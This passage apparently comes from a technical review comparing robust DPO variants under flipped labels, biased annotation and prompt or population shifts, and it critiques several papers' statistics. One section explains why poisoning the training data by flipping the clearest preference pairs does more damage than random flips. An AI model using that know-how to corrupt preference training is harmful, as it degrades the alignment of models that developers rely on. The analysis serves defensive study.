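More recent methods try to identify the wrong labels one by one. Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO compares each pair's margin with the running average over recent pairs. If the margin is unusually negative, the model contradicts the label, so the method trains partly on the reversed label. If the margin is close to the average, the method discourages a strong preference either way. The first 7% of training uses ordinary DPO.

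Their main flip test trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for one pass over UltraFeedback. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, then judged each model's answers to 80 prompts against those of DPO trained on clean labels. These are the win rates in percent:

| Method | No flips | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 54 | 47 | 35 | 27 |
| Dr. DPO | 53 | 46 | 43 | 34 |
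| ROPO (filters out suspicious pairs) | 59 | 55 | 65 | 57 |
| PLC-DPO | 67 | 66 | 71 | 62 |

PLC-DPO leads at every flip rate, but it also leads without flips. The table has no row for DPO trained on the flipped labels, so the gain in robustness over DPO can't be calculated from it. With 80 prompts, the 95% interval is about 11 points either way. Two of the methods score higher at a flip rate of 0.2 than with no flips, presumably by chance.

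The rDPO row may not show results for Chowdhury and colleagues' method. In their list of baselines, Cho and colleagues credit rDPO to Ryan Park and others, whose 2024 paper is about separating answer length from quality. If Cho and colleagues ran Park's method, its collapse when labels are flipped is not evidence against noise correction.

A second experiment is more informative because it compares each method with DPO trained on the same flipped data. Cho and colleagues used a 7B model and averaged win rates over three benchmarks. On the dataset Nectar, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO rose from 50.0% with no added flips to 72.3% at a flip rate of 0.3. On ORPO-mix, another preference dataset, it rose from 50.9% to 69.5%. PLC-DPO seems to resist noise, since it starts level with DPO and pulls ahead as the labels get worse. ROPO improved even more on Nectar, from 25.9% to 69.3%, but a developer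 with good labels would be much worse off using it than DPO.

### Beating DPO trained on clean labels

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, built on this benchmark. Their method, RW-DPO, gives every pair a reliability weight $w_i$. If the model puts probability $p_i$ on the recorded preference, the probability of the label becomes

$$w_ip_i+(1-w_i)(1-p_i).$$

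Setting every weight to $1-\varepsilon$ recovers the flip formula. A label with a weight of 1 is used as given, a label with a weight of one half has no effect, and a label with a weight of zero is reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. With the settings for the language-model test, the weights can't fall below about 0.54, so RW-DPO can nearly ignore suspicious labels but can't reverse them.

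Luo and colleagues took the model, training recipe and evaluation code from Cho and colleagues, but used 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, three random seeds and 2,000 test prompts. They gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. The opponent throughout is DPO trained for two passes on clean labels:

| Passes | Method | No flips | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.2$ | $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
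| 1 | DPO | 37.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| 1 | rDPO | – | 34.1 | 30.1 | 26.8 |
| 1 | cDPO | – | 32.7 | 29.5 | 25.7 |
| 1 | PLC-DPO | 48.5 | 44.8 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| 1 | RW-DPO | 48.8 | 46.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| 2 | DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| 2 | rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| 2 | cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| 2 | PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| 2 | RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

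After two passes, RW-DPO trained with 30% of its labels flipped beats DPO trained with none flipped. Noise resistance alone can't explain this, because a method that undid every flip would only match its own score on clean labels. RW-DPO scores 52.8 on clean labels, already 2.8 points above DPO, and the further rise to 55.1 with flipped labels is within the variation between seeds.

Most of the two-pass methods' advantage over DPO comes from the flips. RW-DPO leads DPO by 2.8 points without flips and by 20.6 at a flip rate of 0.3, a robustness gain of 17.8 points. The gain is 15.7 points for PLC-DPO and 5.5 for rDPO, which is identical to DPO when $\varepsilon=0$.

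After one pass, the result is reversed. RW-DPO leads by 11.0 points without flips but by only 5.2 at a flip rate of 0.3, so its gain is −5.8. PLC-DPO's gain is −4.5. Luo and colleagues explain that the weights depend on the model's own margins, which are too vague early in training to identify errors. The number of updates fits this explanation. One pass over their data takes about 310 updates and two take about 620, while PLC-DPO did resist noise in single passes over ORPO-mix and Nectar, which take roughly 625 and 940.

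PLC-DPO's lead on the original labels may come from correcting errors already in them. Cho and colleagues found that the Skywork reward model disagreed with 22.9% of UltraFeedback's original labels. If those disagreements are errors, adding flips at a rate of 0.3 raises the error rate from 23% to 39%, and even the "no flips" column partly tests noise resistance. In their ablation on the original labels, removing the step that reverses labels lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, so that step accounts for most of its lead. However, the same reward model is also the judge, so these may be errors only by the judge's standard.

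Another possibility is that the new methods move the model further from the reference policy in the same number of updates. DPO was still improving, since the one-pass version had a win rate of only 37.8% against the two-pass version. A third pass or a smaller $\beta$ might close some of the gap. Luo and colleagues compared methods at equal training time, not at equal distance from the reference policy, so this test also lacks the control proposed for the emotion test.

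It is hard to attribute the win rates to finding the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues measured how much of each method's correction fell on flipped pairs. For PLC-DPO, the share was 10%, 20% and 30% at the three flip rates, exactly what a random spread would give. RW-DPO's shares were higher, at 26%, 43% and 51%, yet the two methods have almost the same win rates. However, Luo and colleagues computed PLC-DPO's corrections from the final model, which may by then have learned some of the wrong labels. Cho and colleagues tracked the corrections during training and found that, at a flip rate of 20%, the average weight on reversal was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the rest.

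Preference accuracy on clean test pairs ranks the methods in nearly the reverse order of win rate. After two passes at a flip rate of 0.3, cDPO scored 66.9%, DPO 65.3%, rDPO 64.3%, RW-DPO 61.2% and PLC-DPO 61.0%. The flips lowered DPO's accuracy by only 1.4 points but its win rate by 15.5. The flip formula implies roughly this result, because random flips shrink margins but rarely change their sign. The model therefore still ranks stored pairs about as well, but its own writing improves less. Measured by accuracy, RW-DPO's robustness gain is −2.5.

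The three older losses, cDPO, DPO and rDPO, also behave as their formulas suggest. Near a margin of zero, where training starts, they all push the model in the same direction and differ only in strength, a difference that the AdamW optimizer largely cancels. After one pass over the training data, their win rates are within 1.4 points of one another at every flip rate. By the second pass, the margins are larger and the win rates differ more, with the margin bonus raising the win rate and the margin penalty lowering it.

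### Flipping the clearest pairs

The flip formula assumes the same rate for every pair. Jian and Yang dropped that assumption in a test of deliberate poisoning of the training data. They used Llama-3.2-1B and a version of the fear-and-anger task with 80% of the weight on fear. Each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight texts. One attack flipped pairs at random, and the other flipped those with the largest reward gaps. They varied the flip rate from 0.1 to 0.4 and measured preference accuracy on clean test pairs.

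Every method did worse as the flip rate rose, but the best one depended on the attack. Under random flips, rDPO did best, and its loss is designed for that case. TPO, Jian and Yang's own method, generally beat DPO there and was competitive with Dr. DPO. When the attack targeted the largest gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low rates and TPO overtook all the others at high rates. TPO used only its margin penalty, so its loss was the same as cDPO's for positive margins. Its success here is consistent with Luo and colleagues' results, where cDPO had the best preference accuracy but the worst win rate.

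The targeted attack is much more harmful than one would expect from its overall flip rate, because it flips every chosen pair and no others, making every chosen pair contested. For example, a model might learn a single number, how much to favor reward, from ten pairs whose reward gaps are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. At the start of training, each pair pulls that number up or down in proportion to its gap.

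| Pairs flipped | Pull from correct labels | Pull from flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Largest one | 45 | 10 |
| Largest two | 36 | 19 |
| Largest three | 28 | 27 |
| Largest four | 21 | 34 |

At a flip rate of 0.3, the two pulls almost cancel. At 0.4, the model starts out moving in the wrong direction, even though 60% of the labels are right. If the flips were random, a rate of 0.4 would leave an average net pull of 11 in the right direction.

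This may explain why Dr. DPO loses its advantage. At low flip rates, the correct labels determine the direction of training, so the flipped pairs have high losses and Dr. DPO gives them less weight. Once the flipped pairs determine the direction, the correct pairs have the high losses and Dr. DPO gives those less weight instead. Jian and Yang suggest that TPO benefits from limiting the model's confidence. Tuning may also matter, because they tried assumed flip rates for rDPO only up to 0.2, half the highest rate in the test.

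### Errors that follow a pattern

Honest annotators with a consistent bias can do similar damage. Suppose the better answer is shorter in half of all pairs, and annotators mistakenly pick the longer one 60% of the time in those pairs. They make no mistakes on the other half, so the overall error rate is 30%, as in the random case. But the better answer gets only 40% of the labels when it is shorter, so the majority label is wrong on half of all pairs.

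Correcting for a flip rate of 0.3 makes this worse. Solving the flip formula for the original preference gives $P=(P_{\text{flip}}-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. When the better answer is shorter, this correction lowers the figure from 40% to 25%. When the better answer is longer, it raises the figure from 100% to 175%, which is not a valid probability.

Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in simulations where preferences depend linearly on known features. The angle between the true and estimated preference directions determines how well a fitted model ranks answers. With random flips, DPO's angle averaged 22° over flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and all the robust methods were within half a degree of it. Fitting to correct labels gave 9°. The robust methods mainly restored the strength of the preferences, which the flips had reduced, but did not improve the ranking. When the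 flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution, DPO's angle grew to 34°, and RW-DPO, the best of the robust methods, reached 32°. At a flip rate of 0.4, every method was off by more than 58°.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) studied length bias in a real language task, summarizing Reddit posts. They first trained a reward model on human preferences, then used it to relabel every pair and treated its labels as the ground truth. The longer summary was preferred in 61% of the relabeled pairs. From these data they drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred from 20% to 80% of the time.

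Every label in these sets is correct according to the reward model, so there are no mislabeled pairs for a method to find. The bias comes from which pairs were chosen. The label probability for a given pair hasn't changed, so this isn't strictly a preference shift. A model trained on the 20% set can still learn to favor short summaries, which lowers its score with a judge that tends to prefer long ones.

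Distilled DPO brings back the separate reward model that DPO had made unnecessary. It fits the reward model to the biased data, then trains the language model until its margin on each pair matches the gap between the two rewards. Because that gap is finite, the margin can't grow forever as it can under DPO. A second version, e-DPO, uses five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary wins between 20% and 80% of the time. For each example, it matches whichever of the five is closest to the language model's current preferences, and a penalty keeps the language model near the reference policy.

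When the longer summary won at most half of the training pairs, every method based on distillation got significantly more reward than DPO and IPO, and e-DPO was generally the best. When the longer summary won more than 60%, distillation from a single reward model did best. The comparison was fairer to DPO than most because Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. The best value was higher when the data favored short summaries, so DPO also did better by staying closer to the reference policy when its training data were misleading.

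They also compared the methods on Anthropic's Helpfulness data without added bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, e-DPO won 49.7% of comparisons against DPO and lost 46.9%. This small lead makes it less likely that e-DPO is simply better everywhere, although a judge win rate on one dataset can't be directly compared with a reward on another.

The success of e-DPO depends on knowing what the bias is about. Fisch and colleagues built the five subsets around length, and when the training data favored short summaries, the language model often matched reward models with the opposite bias. An ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training brought no improvement. Real annotators' inconsistencies may follow several patterns at once, and a developer can't build subsets to vary a pattern they haven't thought of.

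### Why flip tests and population shifts reward opposite methods

Dr. DPO and KLDPO both come from distributionally robust optimization, but KLDPO gives badly fitted pairs more weight, using $e^{\ell/\tau}$, while Dr. DPO gives them less, using $e^{-\ell/\tau}$.

The emotion test showed that KLDPO's ideal margin is $\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}$ times DPO's. The same calculation with the sign reversed gives, for $\tau>1$,

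$$m_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=\frac{\tau}{\tau-1}\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability in the training labels. At $\tau=2$ the margin is twice DPO's. For $\tau\le1$ there is no finite optimum, and the margin grows without limit in favor of the majority.

The pair with $P=0.8$ shows the consequence. In the flip test, 30% of the training labels are swapped and the test population still prefers the first answer at a rate of 0.8. In the population test, the training labels are clean but the new population prefers the first answer at a rate of only 0.2. The losses are averages over each test population's labels:

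| Method | Margin, flip test | Loss, flip test | Margin, population test | Loss, population test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| DPO | 0.49 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Dr. DPO, $\tau=2$ | 0.98 | 0.51 | 2.77 | 2.28 |

The ranking of methods reverses between random label flips and a change in preferences. After random flips, the majority is still right and the model is underconfident, so it helps to discount the labels that disagree with the majority. If the majority itself is about to change, confidence hurts performance and it helps to emphasize those labels. A good result in a flip test is therefore no reason to expect a good result on a new population, and for methods that reweight labels this way, it may even suggest a worse one.

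The training data alone often can't show whether to treat minority labels as mistakes or as real preferences. If 20% of the labels on a pair favor the one-line answer, they may come from careless readers or from people who really want one line. Asking the same people again would help, since they would usually repeat a real preference but not a random mistake. UltraFeedback doesn't allow this check because its ratings came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

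## Changing the prompts or the source of the data

A prompt shift changes how often each question comes up but not which answer is preferred, unlike flipped labels or new annotators. This happens, for example, when people start using a chatbot for different things. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, and their theory suggests that it should often do little harm.

### When a pure prompt shift does harm

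The best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how many people ask it. A model that has learned the right margin for every pair keeps those margins when the mix of prompts changes, and no robust loss can improve on them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) argues for ordinary maximum likelihood, the principle behind the DPO loss, when some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true label probabilities. It also argues that large models nearly meet this condition because they are so flexible.

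Suppose that 90% of training prompts are how-to questions and 10% are yes-or-no questions, and that every prompt comes with a long answer and a short one. People prefer the long answer 80% of the time for how-to questions and 30% of the time for yes-or-no questions. After deployment, the two kinds of question are equally common, but people's preferences are the same. A model that can tell the two kinds apart learns a margin of 1.39 in favor of the long answer to how-to questions and 0.85 in favor of the short answer to yes-or-no questions. These margins are still the best possible after the shift. In practice, however, a model may be too limited to represent every preference, or the training data may contain too few examples of some prompts.

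A more limited model has to use one margin for every prompt. In training the long answer wins $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.3=75\%$ of the time, so the margin settles at $\log 3=1.10$, and the model wrongly favors the long answer to yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Loss, how-to | Loss, yes-or-no | Average, training mix | Average, deployment mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate margins | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
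| One margin, ordinary DPO (1.10) | 0.51 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| One margin, best for the deployment mix (0.20) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

A method that guards against an equal mix of prompts would produce the margin in the last row. Robust training is therefore worthwhile for a model this limited, though any current language model can tell a yes-or-no question from a how-to question.

Thin coverage is a more plausible problem. In a dataset of 50 pairs with the same mix, only five would be yes-or-no questions, and there is a 16% chance that most of those five labels favor the long answer. Even a flexible model would then learn the wrong preference. Real datasets are much larger, but they also contain far more than two kinds of prompt. Giving all five labels more weight doesn't change which answer the majority favors, so the dataset needs more yes-or-no questions.

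Reweighting may also have less effect on large networks than the theory implies. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a deep classifier early in training but had less effect once the network had separated the classes. A DPO model that already ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly might behave the same way. And if the training data contained no yes-or-no questions, reweighting could not add them. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the standard guarantee for ordinary training covers only "suitably well-behaved" shifts. That excludes a test set full of prompts unlike any in the training data.

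### Robust training with total variation

Mandal and colleagues designed their methods for shifts in the prompts. They trained Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection that merges several preference datasets. They tested the models on other pairs from the same collection and on two outside sets, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench. HHH Alignment has about 220 comparisons that test whether a model favors helpful, honest and harmless answers. MT-Bench has comparisons between answers to multi-turn questions.

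Their algorithm works on one batch of $n$ training pairs at a time. It looks for the weights $q_i$, summing to one, that make the batch's loss as high as possible while staying within total variation distance $\rho$ of equal weights:

$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|q_i-\frac1n\Big|\le\rho.$$

The solution moves a share $\rho$ of the weight from the pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of eight with $\rho=0.4$, the highest-loss pair's weight rises from 0.125 to 0.525, the three lowest-loss pairs get no weight, and the fourth-lowest drops to 0.1. When $\rho$ is 0.875 or higher, the model learns only from the highest-loss pair in each batch of eight. Mandal and colleagues use the same procedure for reward models and for DPO.

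These weights apply to whole labeled pairs, so the ambiguity set covers changes in the labels as well as the prompts. In the two-domain example, the deployment mix is at a total variation distance of exactly 0.4 from the training mix, and a set restricted to prompts would give the limited model a margin of 0.20. But with labels included, the worst case at $\rho=0.4$ can raise the share of labels for the short answer from 25% to 65% when the margin is positive, and the share for the long answer to 100% when it is negative. The margin therefore settles at zero, and the model learns nothing about length.

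For reward models, the measured benefit is small. On RewardBench, which combines several kinds of preference pair, the ordinary Gemma reward model averaged 72.3% accuracy over five runs, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The robust model reached 72.9% (±0.5) at $\rho=0.2$ but only 61.0% (±4.0) at $\rho=0.4$. With Mistral, no robust version beat the ordinary model's 79.3%. Mandal and colleagues emphasize reasoning, where accuracy on one subset of mathematics problems rose by 23.4 points, but that gain comes from a single run at $\rho=0.4$. Over five runs at the same $\rho$, accuracy on all the reasoning pairs averaged 52.1% (±7.3), well below the ordinary model's 66.8%.

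The DPO results look better. The last two columns give the robustness gains, with Unified-Feedback as the unshifted condition:

| Model and method | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Gain, HHH | Gain, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 60.9 ± 0.02 | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 61.1 ± 0.05 | – | – |
| Gemma-2B, $\rho=0.4$ | 62.2 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.6 | 64.4 ± 0.9 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2B, $\rho=0.8$ | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 70.6 ± 0.4 | 63.5 ± 1.2 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
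| Gemma-2B, $\rho=1.0$ | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 2.6 | 62.5 ± 0.5 | −8.3 | −2.2 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B, $\rho=0.4$ | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B, $\rho=0.8$ | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-7B, $\rho=1.0$ | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 | −4.8 | 5.4 |

With Gemma, robust DPO improves most on the distribution it was trained on. Its robustness gain on HHH Alignment is negative at all six radii that Mandal and colleagues tried. Its best gain on MT-Bench, 2.0 points, is about twice the standard error if the reported spreads are standard errors. But those spreads measure only variation between training runs, not the sampling error of the test set. On a test set of about 220 pairs, the 1.4-point lead at $\rho=0.8$ amounts to three pairs.

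Mistral's results are more encouraging. The gains are zero or positive on both outside sets at every radius up to 0.8, but Mandal and colleagues report no spreads for them, and the largest lead on HHH Alignment is about 11 pairs.

Oddly, the worst-case method raises average accuracy even without any shift. Ordinary DPO may not have finished learning, since it scored 60.9% while a Gemma reward model trained on data from the same collection scored 76.5%. The worst-case method concentrates on badly ranked pairs, which could speed up learning. A second pass of ordinary DPO would show whether that explains the worst-case method's lead.

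Choosing the radius is also difficult in practice, because a developer who doesn't know the new prompts has to choose it using the old ones. For Gemma, that means choosing $\rho=1.0$, which does best on Unified-Feedback but is 4.7 points worse than DPO on HHH Alignment. For Mistral, it means choosing $\rho=0.6$, which beats DPO by more than 4 points on both outside sets.

The outside sets also share sources with the training data. Unified-Feedback includes data from HH-RLHF, which comes from Anthropic, as does HHH Alignment. It also includes conversations from Chatbot Arena, whose creators made MT-Bench. When Mandal and colleagues removed HH-RLHF from the reward models' training data, the ordinary model's accuracy on HHH Alignment fell from 83.3% to 78.2%. The robust versions then scored between 74.1% and 80.6%, depending on the radius. Repeating this experiment with DPO would be a cleaner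 test than the one in the table.

### From HelpSteer2 to HH-RLHF

Sahu and Wells moved further from the training data by testing on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two answers. They used HH-RLHF only for testing. They built the training pairs the way Xu and colleagues had for their leaderboard test, pairing the answers that ArmoRM ranked best and worst among ten Llama answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt.

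They report a "win rate" on at most 1,024 HH-RLHF pairs, but no judge compares any answers. A win is a pair with a positive margin, so the number is a preference accuracy:

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
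| REBEL, Kullback-Leibler | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

On the 1B model, KLDPO leads DPO by 2.0 points. If the errors are standard errors and independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, though a pair-by-pair comparison might be more precise. The chi-squared version of REBEL leads DPO by 5.2 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. But ordinary REBEL, which has no robust loss, leads DPO by 1.7 points, so the robust loss accounts for the other 3.5.

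Sahu and Wells say that all this reflects the robustness of the optimization method, but they give no accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, so the robustness gain is unknown. Their account of the training data also needs clarifying. According to the main text, they did not train on HH-RLHF, but an appendix describes holding out a small test set from a dataset of chosen and rejected answers and using the rest for training. The appendix also mentions training on sources other than HH-RLHF, so the main text is probably right.

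Even a known drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because almost everything changes between training and testing:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | HelpSteer2 | HH-RLHF conversations |
| Answers | Llama's own | Mostly from Anthropic's models |
| Choice of pair | Best and worst of ten | Two answers shown to a crowdworker |
| Labels | ArmoRM | Crowdworkers |

Leaving aside the choice of pair, there are eight combinations, because the prompts, answers and labels can each be old or new. The experiment measures one of them. If DPO had scored 84% on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the 12-point drop could have come entirely from crowdworkers disagreeing with ArmoRM, and not from the new prompts.

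*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2025) reports that a reward model trained for HH-RLHF reached a preference accuracy of only 74.6% on that dataset. The 1B DPO model came within 3 points of that after training on different prompts, answers and labels. The models and test pairs differ, but the comparison suggests that HH-RLHF's labels are hard for any model to predict, and that the shift may have lowered DPO's accuracy very little.

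Tests on generated text have a similar problem. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) moved models from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each model's summary with a reference summary. Before any training on summaries or preferences, Llama-3.1-8B won 45% of comparisons on Reddit and 16% on news, so preference training could not have caused this 29-point gap.

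They also varied the supervised training that comes before DPO. When both stages used only Reddit data, DPO won 38% of comparisons on news. Adding news summaries to the supervised stage raised this to 68%, with the same Reddit preferences. Much of the poor transfer therefore came from the model not having learned to write news summaries, which a robust preference loss doesn't address.

### Training data written by models

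The source of the answers can shift even when the prompts stay the same. Developers often add model-written answers to their training data because human comparisons are expensive, and these answers may differ systematically from the ones people prefer. Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting data as a mixture,

$$P(y\mid x)=\alpha\,Q_0(y\mid x)+\sum_i\beta_i\,Q_i(y\mid x),$$

where $Q_0$ produces the answers people prefer, each $Q_i$ is another source such as a language model, and the shares $\alpha$ and $\beta_i$ sum to one. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the mixing weight of two objectives.)

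Their method, DoRA, first trains small classifiers to estimate the probability that an answer belongs to the preferred source. It turns these estimates into a factor $h_i$ for each training example, which is larger when the answers look more like preferred ones. It then minimizes

$$\lambda\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\,h_i\ell_i/\lambda}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ works like KLDPO's temperature. An example's influence on the update is proportional to $h_i\,e^{h_i\ell_i/\lambda}$. At $\lambda=1$, if two examples both have a loss of 2 but factors of 1.5 and 0.5, the first has 22 times the influence of the second. KLDPO would treat them alike. The factor is meant to stop a few strange examples with very high losses from dominating training, which is a known weakness of worst-case methods.

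In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues added two answers from a Mistral model to each original pair, and reward models scored the resulting sets of four. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers on 400 prompts. On HH-RLHF, DoRA raised the win rate of a version of DPO for ranked lists by 3.0 points for Mistral-7B and 1.5 points for Llama-8B. On summaries, the gains were 2.0 and 4.5 points. With 400 prompts, a win rate of 75% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so none of these gains is decisive alone. DoRA gave LIRE, another method for ranked lists, a much larger gain in one case, from 72.8% to 84.0%, but made it slightly worse in another.

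The original pairs without the added answers provide a rough unshifted condition. There DoRA's lead over plain DPO on HH-RLHF was 0.6 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama. Subtracting these from the leads with added answers gives robustness gains of 2.4 and −1.0 points, which is no clear sign of a benefit specific to mixed data. (The loss and the fine-tuning method also differ between the two experiments.)

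The win rate is a strange measure for this purpose. If the preferred answers are the target, a model that reproduced their distribution perfectly would win half the comparisons against them. Even without DoRA, the version of DPO for ranked lists won 75% of its HH-RLHF comparisons with Mistral and 81% with Llama, so GPT-4o's judgments depend on something other than how well the model matches the preferred answers. Karouzos and colleagues instead treated a larger model's answer as preferred and the dataset's original answer as rejected. On news summaries, DPO trained on such pairs won 78.5% of comparisons against the dataset's own summaries. The high score is not surprising, because the training had taught the model to reject those summaries. The models' answers also became less varied.

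DoRA depends on a clear difference between sources. With UltraFeedback, whose preferred answers come from many models, it lowered DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.8% to 18.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the classifier works less well when the preferred answers have no single source.

Their results also raise a question about the HH-RLHF test by Sahu and Wells. For Llama-8B on the original pairs, GPT-4o gave DPO, robust DPO and DPO with DoRA win rates of 72.9%, 74.2% and 75.4%. Sahu and Wells report the same three numbers for DPO, WDPO and KLDPO on their 8B model, and the lose rates of the first two also match. The two papers differ in training data, in measure and in two of the three methods, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The 8B column is better not relied on until the match is explained.

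### Changing only the prompts

An experiment can isolate a prompt shift by using new prompts with the same answer generator and annotators. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested reward models by shifting the prompts alone, the responses alone, or both.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, came closest to this design with DPO. They trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on comparisons of news summaries that the same people had labeled. In another test, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had newer Llama models write the answers and GPT-4 label them. In both tests, DPO's margins ranked the pairs less accurately than a separate reward model trained on the same data. Across a wider set of experiments that mixed several kinds of shift, the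 separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of cases without a shift and in over 90% with one.

This is evidence that DPO can perform worse under a prompt shift, but Lin and colleagues did not test any robust variant. They also kept the labelers fixed but did not control which systems wrote the summaries, so the answers in the news test may have shifted too.

Sahu and Wells already have most of what a cleaner test needs. One could evaluate their trained models on four sets of pairs:

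| Test set | Prompts | Answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | HelpSteer2, held out | Original Llama | ArmoRM |
| B | HH-RLHF | Original Llama | ArmoRM |
| C | HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | ArmoRM |
| D | HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers |

If the same frozen Llama model writes ten answers to every prompt and ArmoRM picks the best and worst in the same way, only the prompts change between A and B. The robust method's lead over DPO on B, minus its lead on A, is then its robustness gain under a prompt shift. C adds the new answers and a less extreme choice of pairs, and D adds the new annotators. Sahu and Wells measured only D. ArmoRM labels pairs automatically, so A and B could have 10,000 pairs each, which would reduce the standard error of each accuracy to less than half a percentage point. With human annotators, the same panel would have to label both sets. The panel might prefer brevity in one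 set and detail in the other, which is fine as long as its preferences for any given prompt stay the same.

A lower score on B could still mean that HH-RLHF prompts are harder, even for a model trained on many of them. Training another DPO model on separate HH-RLHF prompts, with the same generator, labeler and number of pairs, would test this. If that model scores no higher on B than the one trained on HelpSteer2, the unfamiliar prompts did not measurably lower the score, and there is no loss for a robust method to recover.

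## Applying group, prompt and preference shifts to the same models

The experiments so far used different models and data, so their results don't show which kind of shift does the most harm or whether a method that withstands one also withstands the others. Jian and Yang built a benchmark that applies several shifts to the same trained models.

### One emotion task, four shifts

The benchmark extends the fear-and-anger test and uses English Twitter messages. One example in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "emotion"* is "im feeling quite sad and sorry for myself", whose first four tokens, roughly "im feeling quite sad", would be the prompt. As in Jian and Yang's poisoning test, training gives fear 80% of the weight ($\alpha=0.2$), and each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight continuations. They dropped pairs whose scores were less than 0.02 apart.

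Jian and Yang then sorted the examples into six clusters of similar texts, using an automatic method (K-means) on the embeddings of prompts and answers. These clusters stand in for groups of users. Apart from an unshifted test set, there are four shifted ones:

| Test set | Cluster shares (%) | Prompts | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted, as in training | 40, 25, 15, 10, 7, 3 | Original | 0.2 |
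| Group shift | Equal | Original | 0.2 |
| Prompt shift | As in training | At most one word replaced by a synonym | 0.2 |
| Preference shift | As in training | Original | 0.8 |
| Combined shift | Equal | At most one word replaced by a synonym | 0.8 |

Their method, TPO, has a component for each kind of shift. For group shifts, it gives more weight to clusters with high losses. For prompt shifts, it nudges the prompt's embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, and for preference shifts, it penalizes large margins. They also trained versions with only one component switched on.

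The design has two strengths. Every score is an average over three random seeds, and Jian and Yang chose each method's settings by its average accuracy on unshifted validation data, as a developer would have to. But the tuning was uneven. TPO's search ranges allow 640 combinations of settings, while DPO ran with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, so the benchmark again lacks a DPO control with a stronger penalty.

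### A ranking that depends on the base model

Jian and Yang ran the main comparison on two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B from Alibaba and Llama-3.2-1B. These are the average preference accuracies in percent:

| Base model | Method | Unshifted | Group | Prompt | Preference | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DPO | 86.87 | 81.80 | 83.17 | 82.93 | 82.60 |
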